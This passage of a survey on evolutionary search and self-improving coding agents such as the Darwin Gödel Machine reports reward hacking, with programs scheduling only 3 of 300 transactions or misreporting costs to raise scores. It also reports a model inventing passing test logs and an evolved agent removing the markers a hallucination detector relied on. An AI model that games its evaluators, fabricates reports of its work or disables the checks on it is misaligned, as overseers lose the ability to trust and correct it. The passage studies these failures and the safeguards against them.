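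The choice of model made a larger difference than any of these details. Oved and colleagues repeated the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the three computer-systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling with the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
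|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Haiku) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Haiku) |
| Planning data transfers (Cloudcast) | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini) |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini) |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution was hardly worth using for Cloudcast, but with Gemini it scored more than 50% higher than sampling. The headline result of 12 in 15 comes from one model on five tasks, so it doesn't show that evolution rarely helps.

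### A schedule with three transactions

In the transaction task, a program must schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. Before Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs, evolution's best result was 5.06 times as good as the best from sampling. But evolution's best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator measured how fast the schedule ran but did not check that it was complete. Once they counted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

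This is score exploitation, as in the evolved programs of the 1990s and 2000s, and selection made it worse. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Independent sampling can also find such a trick, but later samples don't inherit it. An evolutionary run favours the exploit as a parent because it has the highest score, and then uses much of the remaining budget on copies.

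On this task, the winning program used an exploit in only 3 of 120 runs, but a user who kept only the best program from all runs would have picked one that did. In the Cloudcast task, some programs misreported the price of their data transfers. The logs for the PRISM task already recorded how many requests each program served, so Oved and colleagues could exclude programs that served as few as 2% of them. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked every solution for validity, and no exploits turned up.

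Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a merely inaccurate evaluator in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*. They were searching for quantum error-correcting codes, which spread a few units of quantum information over many physical ones. A code's distance is the smallest number of physical units in which errors can damage the information unnoticed, so a higher distance is better. Calculating it exactly is slow, so the evaluator used a quick estimate that can be too high but never too low.

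The search soon settled on codes in which two polynomials, A and B, are equal. All such codes have a distance of 2, which makes them practically useless. For one of them, the quick method still estimated a distance of 14 after 1.5 million trials, while an exact solver found the true value in under a second. Some estimates in the search were 12 times too high. Cruz-Benito and colleagues therefore added the exact solver to the loop for the most promising candidates. The search eventually produced 465 distinct codes for about $400 in model calls, including some with new combinations of size and distance.

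### What changes during a run

A final score doesn't show which changes produced it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents EvoTrace, the complete records of 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs cover four open systems (including ShinkaEvolve), five language models, and 16 tasks in mathematics and programming contests.

The most common kind of edit was retuning constants, such as a step size or a number of repetitions. Edits that changed the method itself were less common but more likely to help. The odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as high for changes to the program's overall structure as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for changes that made the program more efficient. The odds ratio for adding an outside software library was 3.58, but it is based on only 104 edits. A language model assigned the categories,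 and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators except for edits that added a library.

About 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. These lines typically returned five iterations after they were deleted, and their share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. A restored line may work if the code around it has changed, but the pattern suggests that the model often retries something because the prompt doesn't show that an earlier edit removed it.

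The final program also had few ancestors for a method that depends on inheritance. The median chain from the initial program to the best one was six steps long on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the best program, though some of these may have been useful as examples in prompts.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the progress was just tuning. They write a program as *s*(θ), where *s* is its structure and θ the list of its adjustable constants, and define the tuning gap as

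Δ = (best score of the evolutionary run) − max over θ of *f*(*s*₀(θ))

where *f* is the evaluator and *s*₀ the structure of a program from the middle of the run. A large positive gap means that the run ended with a better structure. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning the earlier program would have done just as well.

They estimated the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose each new setting, and allowed 24 tests per program. On the mathematical tasks, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. In one Heilbronn run, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

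Heilbronn was also the task where evolution most clearly beat independent sampling with GPT-5 mini. Part of that advantage may come from adjusting constants, which independent sampling can't do because each program is generated without the scores of earlier ones. If so, sampling followed by ordinary tuning, which neither study tested, could close much of the gap with little extra compute.

The contest problems gave another reason to distrust the final score. Each has a public test, which the search can use, and a private test, which determines the official ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that programs with better public scores did worse on the private test. In one ShinkaEvolve run, the public score improved while the rating on the private test fell by 1,610 points.

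### Keeping only the best program

Beck and colleagues propose Hill Sampling as a compromise between evolution and independent sampling. It keeps only one program, the best so far. In each round, the language model writes N separate edits of that program, with N set to 64 or 512. The best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as high. The method has no archive, islands, or rules for preserving variety.

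Beck and colleagues tested Hill Sampling on three mathematical problems, using a different open model for each. On the 26-circle problem, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores, and they beat repeated edits of the original program. The best run took 14 rounds, or about 7,000 model responses, and less than five hours on eight graphics processors. It scored 2.6359831, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.6358628. Beck and colleagues call this a new published record, though it beats the previous record, which was also higher than AlphaEvolve's score, by less than 0.00000001. Hill Sampling also did slightly better than AlphaEvolve on a problem by Paul Erdős about overlapping functions.

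The methods did less well on the problem about sums and differences of sets, where they all got stuck at the same best score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. Beck and colleagues traced this partly to the initial program, which looked for sets of whole numbers below 250, although the best known sets contain numbers that may be in the millions. Hill Sampling reached 99% in a separate run with another model, a longer time limit, no initial program and a hint about the size of the numbers. Inheritance can thus hold a search back, because every edit starts from the same unsuitable program.

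Beck and colleagues also tried adding parts of the more complex systems, mostly on the Erdős problem. They kept several top programs instead of one, mixed in dissimilar programs, divided the population into groups, and showed the model the output of its code. None of these changes gave a significant advantage. They used only three random seeds per method, so they could have missed a small advantage, but a large one seems unlikely on this problem.

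In the earlier example of the coding agent's editor, a search without an archive got stuck, but it could flip only one switch at a time. When a language model writes 512 edits per round, one of them may well make all the needed changes at once. An archive should be more useful when reaching a better design takes many steps through poor ones, or when the user wants many different designs instead of one.

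The search for quantum codes had the second kind of goal. A run with a population of 1,000 found every code that a run with a population of 100 did, but it also had twice as many iterations. The larger run found only one slight improvement in its last 275 iterations.

A conventional genetic algorithm, which Cruz-Benito and colleagues ran among their controls, can search for such codes without a language model. Every pair of three-term polynomials defines a valid code, so a random change to an exponent can't break the code the way a random change to a computer program can break the program. But a language model can propose a general pattern, such as setting an exponent to one third of the code's width, that produces codes of many sizes. Whether that justifies the extra compute depends on how regular the good codes are. If they follow no pattern that the model can express, random changes may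 do better.

### Which tasks reward inheritance

A rough calculation helps explain why the results differ so much between tasks and models. Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each one right in a single attempt. A fresh attempt will contain all five about once in 100,000 tries. A search that keeps each improvement and then works on the next needs about ten proposals for each, or 50 in total. Even if a proposal takes six times as much compute as a fresh attempt, the search uses more than 300 times less compute overall.

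A better model might have a nine in ten chance of making each improvement. Then 59% of its fresh attempts would contain all five, and inheritance would add almost nothing. Inheritance can therefore help one model but not another on the same task, as happened with Cloudcast. Gains from evolution on today's hard problems may also shrink as models improve, although people would then presumably move on to harder problems.

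The calculation assumes that the score rises with every improvement. If it rises only once all five improvements are in place, the search has no basis for choosing which unfinished programs to keep. Thompson's first evaluator for his tone-detecting circuit failed for a similar reason. The Heilbronn problem is close to ideal in this respect, because moving a single point can enlarge the smallest triangle slightly, and the evaluator measures the change exactly.

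Noise in the test scores also has to be small compared with a typical improvement, because a program that scores well by luck passes its faults on to its descendants. Running more tests on each program reduces the noise but leaves less money for proposing new programs.

An agent's own scaffold is a long program that took its designers many steps to build. A model is unlikely to write an equally good one from scratch, so it makes sense to edit the existing version. But the case for inheritance is weaker because scores on sample tasks are noisy, each test can cost several dollars, and a simple scaffold such as majority voting may already be hard to beat.

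## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's scaffold is an ordinary software project, so an agent that can repair other people's programs can try to improve its own scaffold. Gödel Agent, for example, patches its own program while it is running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent, by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues) edits its entire codebase between rounds of testing. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA's best agent so far becomes the meta agent. One part of it studies the archive and proposes an improvement, another part codes the change, and an independent check follows.

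Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It has the same aim as the original Gödel machine but accepts changes based on test scores instead of proofs. The DGM edits only its scaffold, which is written in Python, and keeps the parameters of its language models frozen.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with a single simple agent that has two tools, a command line and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each iteration then produces one new agent:

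1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a benchmark task the parent failed. It chooses one general improvement and describes it the way a user would report an issue to a software project.
3. The parent receives this description as a coding task and makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set.
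5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

People designed much of this procedure. The agent can't change the selection rule or the archive, and *Hyperagents* notes that the step that generates the instructions is also fixed and handcrafted. The prompt for o1 contains design advice, such as making every tool work for any project. In effect, o1 specifies what to build and the agent builds it. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself, and say they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.

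### Choosing a parent

Let αᵢ be the share of benchmark tasks that agent *i* solves, and *n*ᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight and its chance of selection are

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*ᵢ)

*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls as the agent has more working children, so the search also tries agents it has explored less. Suppose the archive holds only two agents, a strong one with four working children and a weaker one with none:

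| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 46% |
| Weaker | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.119 | 54% |

The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. If neither had any children, the stronger agent would have an 81% chance of being chosen. Broken children don't count, so an agent that produces only broken children keeps its full weight and can use up many iterations.

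### The 2025 results

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and hidden tests check the agent's fix. They used the Verified subset, which people had checked to be solvable. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the agent's work, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, where Claude edited the agents and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are from 2025, and the models are no longer current.

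The first change on the way to the best SWE-bench agent made the agent check its repair before submitting it. If the repair was empty or changed only test files, the agent started again, making at most three attempts. The DGM then improved the editor, adding a way to view selected lines and later a command that replaces a piece of text only if that text appears exactly once. It added a step that summarised older messages when a conversation grew too long for the model. The DGM also had the agent write several solutions and ask another model to choose the best, and gave the agent a record of earlier attempts to use in later ones.

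A programmer might have suggested most of these features. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the starting agent simple, so part of the gain came from removing handicaps such as the whole-file editor. The search reached about the same level as OpenHands, an existing hand-built agent that used the same Claude model and solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks.

### Did the agents get better at improving agents?

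Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM with some of its parts removed to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a set of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

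The last version lacks selection as well as an archive, because it continues from the latest agent even when that agent is worse than its parent. Comparing against it therefore doesn't isolate the archive's effect. The SICA-like version is a fairer comparison, and the archive added 10 points over it on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a search that always builds on the best agent would probably have abandoned them.

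The version in which the starting agent makes every edit helps test whether the system improves its own ability to improve. If the evolved agents had become better at editing agents, the search should be slower with the original editor, and it was. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code in the full DGM, where evolved agents make edits, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made them all.

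But the full run cost about $22,000 and the run with the original editor about $10,000, so the comparison matches the number of agents but not the spending. More spending might not have closed the gap, since the gains with the original editor tapered off early. The gap could also be due to luck. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If runs with the original editor vary about as much, a score of 28.0% is too low to be bad luck. There is no such estimate for SWE-bench.

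In the two runs, the editing agents also modified different agents. The full DGM may have produced fewer broken children because its parents' code was harder to break, not because the parents were better at programming. Having the starting agent and the final agent both edit the same third agent would separate the two explanations, but the experiments did not include this test.

### Moving the scaffold to other models

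If the improvements are general, the evolved scaffold should also help language models not used to evaluate it during the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model put into the scaffold | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
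| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench gains are large, but each Polyglot gain is only about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the score on Polyglot from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger improvement than 80 iterations of evolution achieved. One likely reason is that o3-mini, unlike the Claude models, had trouble with the simple scaffold on these exercises.

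The scaffold transferred better between tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them.

### Invented test logs and a disabled detector

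With very long contexts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one log, it invented test output showing six passed tests and a running time of 0.001 seconds, then said the problem was fixed. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, explains that this can do lasting damage because the invented log becomes part of the agent's context, and the agent later treats it as evidence that its changes passed.

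Zhang and colleagues then tried to eliminate invented tool calls through evolutionary search. Their scaffold put special markers around every real tool call in the log. A model that imitates earlier log entries tends to copy the markers, so a detector searched the model's own text for them. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for showing no invented calls and one more for using tools every time.

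In a run of 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 with partly genuine fixes, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model therefore had no markers to copy, and the detector would have found none even if the agent was still inventing results.

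The researchers caught this because the archive stores every agent's code and ancestry, so anyone could look up the edit behind the sudden perfect score and see the missing markers. That worked for a short change to a small program, but it would be much harder with thousands of edits or a change with less obvious effects.

Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the detector's code, because cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it, but the detector still relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. Lenat solved a similar problem in Eurisko by making a small part of the program impossible to change. In the DGM, the protected part would have to include the logging code as well as the detector.

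### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving agents, since editing an agent is a coding task. This is plausible but incomplete. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tested how well current agents develop other agents, found failures that had little to do with coding. Weak runs often settled early on a minimal design and stopped developing it. Agents rarely tracked the remaining time, and some lost all their results when time ran out. Successful agents spent longer on the design and used the scoring program sparingly.

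The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), by Wenyi Wang and colleagues, therefore selects parents by how well their descendants do. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term from biology, and HGM adds up the results of the whole clade. In an invented example where each agent attempts 60 tasks, agent A solves 30 and its three children solve 24 each, while agent B solves 24 and its two children solve 33 each. A's clade has solved 102 of 240 tasks, or 42.5%, and B's has solved 90 of 180, or 50%. The DGM's formula would favour A on its score, while HGM favours B.

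HGM doesn't simply take the clade with the highest percentage, because a small clade may have been lucky. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe the rule. For each agent, HGM draws a random number from

Beta(κ(1 + *S*), κ(1 + *F*))

where *S* and *F* are the numbers of tasks that its clade has solved and failed, and κ controls how much the draws vary. The distribution centres near the clade's success rate and is wider when there are few results. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent, so a little-tested clade still gets a chance. HGM also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or run one more test on an existing one, which can save a lot of testing on agents that look poor early on.

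*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true clade value would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate this value from the descendants produced so far, and a new agent has none.

### Learning from more than one agent

In the DGM, each diagnosis uses the records of one parent, so if one branch of the archive produces a better editor and another a useful retry routine, neither branch can use the other's improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) instead selects two parents at a time and gives each the other's code changes, task logs and test results. It chooses parents by multiplying each agent's score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its nearest neighbours solve.

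GEA, a system by Weng and colleagues, solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the DGM that produced the same number of agents with the same models. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. GEA's SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 71.0% during the run, but the researchers switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for the last third, so the rise combines the effects of a better scaffold and a better model. The switch doesn't confound the comparison with the DGM, because both systems changed models at the same stage.

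The Mendel Gödel Machine builds on HGM and adds two kinds of comparison. It can show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, to find a weakness they share, or show it how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. If a failed task depends on six parts of the scaffold and one is faulty, an editor that picks a part at random has a one in six chance of picking the faulty one. If a second failed task depends on only two of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the chance rises to one in two.

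Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this and report faster progress in simulations. However, the simulations set the advantage of comparing in advance, so they show only what follows if comparisons help. In experiments with a real model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. This before-and-after figure doesn't show how much the new comparisons contributed. The paper also reports consistent gains over earlier methods on both benchmarks.

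*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), a method that uses the records of every agent tested so far. Before each edit, a program tallies how every agent did on the failed task, and a language model looks for a pattern. In one case, 17 agents had attempted a task from the Django project. Six solved it, ten submitted an empty repair, and one changed only the tests. Earlier agents had responded to such failures by allowing more retries, which had not reliably helped. PCE instead found that an agent could finish without checking that it had produced a repair, and the next child agent added that check.

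Yan and colleagues compared PCE with GEA using the same models, starting scaffold, selection rule and number of agents. These are the like-for-like results for the two newer methods:

| Methods compared | Models solving the tasks | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM → GEA | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% → 71.0% | 68.3% → 88.3% |
| GEA → PCE | DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash | 68.9% → 72.1% | 90.8% → 96.7% |

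The results in the rows come from different models and starting scaffolds, so the gains can't be added together. PCE's starting agent already solved 52.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 65.1% of the Polyglot tasks.

The evidence for PCE is strongest on Polyglot, where the worst of its three runs found a better agent than the best of GEA's three. The advantage may come from summarizing the whole population. In single runs with parts of the method removed, versions that had any such summary ended at 98% or more on the search tasks, compared with 90% to 93% for versions without one. Giving the diagnosing model a separate note on every agent didn't help nearly as much as counting outcomes or describing a common pattern.

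Yan and colleagues explain the advantage partly by a gap between the best agent and the population. In GEA's Polyglot runs, at least one agent solved each of the 60 search tasks, but the best agent in a run solved only 86% of them on average. They conclude that useful abilities remain spread across the population. Some of the gap is luck, though, because one unchanged agent can produce a similar gap by succeeding at different tasks on different attempts. When they tested GEA's selected agent five times, it averaged 92%, and the five attempts together covered all 60 tasks.

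### Luck and overfitting

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good its winner is, as the selection of scaffolds for mathematics questions showed earlier. Yan and colleagues retested the winners on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. GEA's best agent fell from 71.7% to an average of 66.3%, and PCE's from 75.0% to 70.3%. On Polyglot, PCE's winner fell from 100% to 96.0%, while GEA's rose slightly. About 5 points of the winning SWE-bench scores were therefore luck, but a gain of 10 to 14 points over the starting agent remained after retesting.

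Overfitting would be more serious, because retesting on the same tasks can't reveal it. The DGM could have overfitted in two ways. First, its diagnosing model had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so its suggestions could have included how to pass a particular one. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. Second, they measured the best agent's SWE-bench score on tasks that had helped to identify it as the best.

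Yan and colleagues provide a better check, with tasks that played no part in the search:

| Tasks kept out of the search | Starting agent | GEA | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 SWE-bench tasks | 50.0% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| 60 SWE-bench tasks from 12 projects | 53.3% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| 165 Polyglot tasks | 62.4% | 90.3% | 97.0% |

Both methods clearly beat the starting agent on every set, so most of the improvements they found were not specific to the search tasks. The difference between the methods is less certain on SWE-bench, where PCE solved 102 of the 140 tasks in a single attempt and GEA solved 98, a gap that could be due to chance. All three sets come from the same two benchmarks, and many of the tasks come from public projects that the language models may have seen in training. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would perform on private software or on work without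 a test suite.

### What the search costs

Testing probably accounted for most of the $22,000 cost of the DGM's run, which took about two weeks. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and around 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code. Testing those agents on 60 tasks each would cost roughly $14,000, not counting the extra tests for the leading agents. On Polyglot with o3-mini, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost only $5, so the price depends mainly on the tasks and the model.

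Better methods can reduce token use. In the main SWE-bench comparison, PCE used 1.92 billion tokens and GEA used 2.98 billion, although PCE ran more tests. PCE used extra tokens to analyze the population, but saved more than that because the resulting agents needed much shorter attempts per task.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, asked when an automated search pays for itself. They tested meta agents like ADAS, which design other agents but don't edit themselves, on four sets of questions in mathematics, reading, general knowledge and science. If the search costs *C*₀ and the resulting agent costs *c* per question, answering *n* questions costs *C*₀ + *nc*. The search pays for itself once the total cost per correct answer falls below that of a hand-designed agent.

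Suppose a hand-designed agent costs 1 cent per question and gets half of them right, so each correct answer costs 2 cents. A $20 search finds an agent that costs 1.1 cents per question and gets 60% right. On average, the new agent gets 60 correct answers per 100 questions for $1.10, and the same number from the hand-designed agent would cost $1.20. The new agent saves 10 cents per 100 questions, so the search pays for itself after 20,000 questions. If the new agent cost 1.2 cents or more per question, the search would never pay for itself.

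In the real experiment, the search broke even at about 15,000 questions on two of the four sets and never on the other two. The designed agents were more accurate but more expensive to run. This calculation is strict because it leaves out the value of solving problems that the cheaper agent can't solve. A company might be willing to pay more per repair for an agent that fixes twice as many bugs.

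El and colleagues also tested whether the meta agent learned from its earlier designs. Showing it all of them, as ADAS does, gave worse results than showing it none. Showing it only the best ones gave the best scores during the search, but the advantage disappeared on new questions:

| Earlier designs shown to the meta agent | Average score on new questions |
|---|---|
| No search (best initial agent) | 49.0% |
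| All | 52.2% |
| None | 55.9% |
| The best seven | 55.2% |

With three runs per method, the difference between the last two is too small to matter. This agrees with the earlier finding that independent sampling can match evolution at designing small scaffolds. Inheritance should help more with the DGM's larger scaffolds, but nobody has shown this by giving independent sampling the same budget on SWE-bench.

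The value of a search also depends on the available alternatives. The DGM's $22,000 search greatly improved on its starting agent but not on OpenHands, a hand-built agent that was freely available and used the same model. Zhang and colleagues reply that skilled engineers are expensive too, which is fair if no suitable scaffold exists yet. GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, close to the 71.8% that OpenHands scored with GPT-5, but the two agents used different models, so the comparison can't show which scaffold is better.

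A better model with an unevolved scaffold can also outperform an older model with an evolved one. Yan and colleagues' starting agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 52.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks on which the DGM's best agent had scored 50.0% a year earlier. Evolution still added 20 points to the newer model's score, though the gain might be smaller with the model's reasoning mode on, which Yan and colleagues had switched off. They also ran seven other models with the scaffold that PCE evolved on Polyglot. Every model scored higher than it did with the starting scaffold, by about 26 points on average across the search tasks. If that holds for future models, a company could pay for one search and use the result for several generations of models.

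## Agents that revise how they improve

The DGM's experiments did not show whether its evolved agents had become better editors or just had code that was easier to edit. The swap test can distinguish these explanations by giving the original and evolved improvement procedures the same task agent and the same number of attempts.

*Hyperagents* turns this test into a measure called improvement@k. For a meta agent M and a task agent A,

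imp@k(M, A) = (test score of the best of *k* agents that M derives from A) − (test score of A)

M can build on its own earlier attempts but can't change itself. The best of the *k* agents is the one that performs best on a separate set of validation tasks. If two improvers start from the same A, the one with the higher imp@k is better. The measure fixes the number of attempts but not the spending.

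### Why skill at a task may not carry over

The DGM's agents can use the same coding skill to repair software and to edit themselves. An agent that writes poems, reviews papers or grades mathematics lacks this advantage, because getting better at its task doesn't help it debug its own program. Selecting the best reviewer, for example, may not improve the part of the system that edits code.

Engineers can write an improvement procedure for each field by hand, but then their design limits what the search can find. Adding a third agent to improve the meta agent leaves the same problem, because the third agent is then the fixed part. The alternative is to let the meta agent edit its own code.

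According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Schmidhuber described an evolutionary process in 1987 that searched over learning procedures as well as solutions. An early version of this idea with language models was STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman et al., 2023). *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) cites STOP as an example of a program that applies its improvement procedure to that procedure's own code. Later work has extended the idea to whole agents with tools and memory, kept archives of earlier versions, and tested whether an evolved improver is useful in a field it was not developed in.

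### A program that edits its own improver

*Hyperagents* describes DGM-H, a system that keeps the DGM's archive but lets the meta agent decide what to change in the program it shares with the task agent, including the meta agent's own code. In the starting version, the task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent has a command line and a file editor, can read earlier results, and is told only to modify any part of the code.

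The researchers ran DGM-H in three fields. On the Polyglot coding exercises, it improved about as much as the DGM had, although nobody had designed it for coding. In the other two fields, which it had to master in the same run of 100 iterations, success did not depend mainly on programming:

- In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it.
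- In reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's movements, and a simulated four-legged robot then learns by trial and error to score highly. During the search the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible, for which jumping works better than standing tall.

The table gives the median of five runs on the test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

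| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these fields | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
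| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. The fix also affected the robotics results, because an agent that got none of its first ten papers right skipped the full tests in both fields.

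*Hyperagents* reports that DGM-H significantly outperformed the versions with a fixed meta agent, with no archive, and with the DGM's original instructions. With five runs per method, a two-sided signed-rank test on the runs can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the reported p < 0.05 presumably comes from one-sided tests. The starting meta agent is also a weak baseline, since in most runs it never fixed the answer format. The DGM with instructions hand-written for the task is a much stronger baseline. DGM-H did at least as well as this version, which is useful, but its lead was not significant in either field.

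DGM-H also added features that help with improvement in general. One was a tracker that records every generation's score and compares the average of the last five with that of the five before. Another was a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, the agent noted that generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but accepted too few, while generation 64 judged 61% correctly and was more balanced. It planned to combine the two. It later noted that generation 66 had fallen to 52% accuracy and was accepting 94% of papers. The agent blamed an overcorrection in generation 65 and wrote a prompt with clearer grounds for rejection.

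### Moving the improver to another field

For the swap test, the researchers used a field that DGM-H had not seen, the grading of solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent receives a problem, a candidate solution, reference solutions and guidelines, and has to predict which of four grades an expert gave. From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers took one evolved program, chosen by how much its descendants had improved in the original fields. They then kept its meta agent fixed for 50 iterations. They also transferred the two parts of the program separately:

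| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The first and third rows show the results of the swap test. The evolved meta agent did far better, and it accounts for nearly all of the benefit of transferring the whole program. Agents from the DGM with hand-written instructions gained nothing when the researchers moved them to mathematics, so good results in the original fields were not enough to produce gains in a new one.

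This is good evidence that a program can get better at making improvements, but the size of the effect depends on the weak starting point. The original task agent again scored zero because of its output format, while random guesses among the four grades would score 0.25. A fairer test might start from an agent that already answers in the right format, or compare the evolved meta agent with one that a competent engineer wrote in an afternoon.

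The advantage also shrank when the researchers let the meta agent keep changing itself for 200 iterations. DGM-H reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) starting from the evolved programs and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) starting from scratch, a difference that was not significant. The earlier self-improvement had saved time without clearly raising the final score. *Hyperagents* points out that gains are harder to make near the top of the range, and the best existing hand-made grader scored 0.670 on this test. When the researchers combined that grader with an evolved meta agent, DGM-H raised the grader's score to 0.700 on the test and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, although the average size of its grading errors hardly changed.

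The researchers kept the language models, tasks and tests fixed, and did the same with the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. They also tried letting the system change that rule, but those results are preliminary. They conclude that they have not yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Two other tests of the improver

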